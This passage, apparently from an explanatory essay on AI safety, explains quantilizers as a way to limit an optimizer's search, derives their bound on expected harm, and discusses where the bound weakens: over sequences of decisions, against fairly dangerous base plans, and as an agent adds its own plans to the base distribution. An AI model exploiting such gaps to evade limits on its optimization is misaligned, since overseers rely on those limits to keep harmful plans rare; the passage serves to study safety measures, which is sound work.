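Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as a way to limit the search directly. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over plans, such as the plans that a competent person might try. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their total probability under γ is q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability:

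Q(a) = γ(a)/q if plan a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to choosing the highest-scoring plan that the base distribution allows.

The method guarantees a limit on costs that nobody has measured. Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ_{a in top q} γ(a)c(a)/q ≤ (1/q) Σ_a γ(a)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

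The inequality holds because adding the remaining plans cannot decrease the sum. If the base distribution leads to disaster one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 does so at most one time in a million, no matter how inaccurate the score is for disastrous plans.

The table applies this to the earlier two-feature example, with the original model's responses as the base distribution and the same score as before.

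| q | Average response | Average score | Largest possible increase in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | 4 | None |
| 0.1 | (2.2, 0.22) | 9.0 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | (2.9, 0.29) | 11.5 | 100 times |
| 0.000001 | (4.5, 0.45) | 18.0 | 1,000,000 times |

The average response keeps the proportions of a real example, as under a KL penalty, but the quantilizer limits rare events more strictly. In the heavy-tailed case from Kwa and colleagues, a policy could raise the frequency of an extreme response from one in a billion to 1% at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could raise it to one in a million at most.

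The guarantee offers little protection if ordinary plans in the base distribution are already fairly dangerous, because it allows up to 1,000 times their expected harm. The limit also weakens over a series of decisions. A system that makes ten decisions with q = 0.1 for each could make a particular sequence ten billion times more likely than it was under the base distribution.

### When people want something new

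Limits based on typical plans are least useful when people want an outcome that has never occurred. Suppose one plan in a trillion would cure a certain disease, and one in ten billion would only appear to. A quantilizer that chose only among apparent cures would pick a false one about 99% of the time, and its q would be about one in ten billion, which would make its guarantee worthless. The same problem affects KL penalties and guided diffusion, which also rely on a model of what is normal. Critics of Grace's argument add that most good futures would probably look strange to people today, so a strong preference for familiar plans would exclude them.

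Optimists reply that the model of what is normal can grow. An agent could carry out a slightly unusual plan, learn from the result and then treat similar plans as familiar. People seem to imagine and plan for unfamiliar futures without much difficulty. However, the guarantee for quantilizers was reassuring because the base distribution resembled human behaviour, which people have reason to think is fairly safe. Each time the agent adds its own plans to the distribution, there is less reason to think the distribution is safe.

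One participant in the debate over Grace's post suggested an experiment: train a diffusion model on every kind of picture except faces, then use a classifier to guide it towards faces. He predicted that it would be very difficult or impossible to get good faces that weren't strange and nightmarish.

Existing results are mixed. The cat classifier Clark and colleagues used gave their generator's mice cat-like textures but mostly not a cat's shape, so the score did not supply what the prompt had left out. But Nguyen and colleagues' generator drew cut-up objects when such images activated a classifier's units, so it could go beyond its training data at least by rearranging familiar content.
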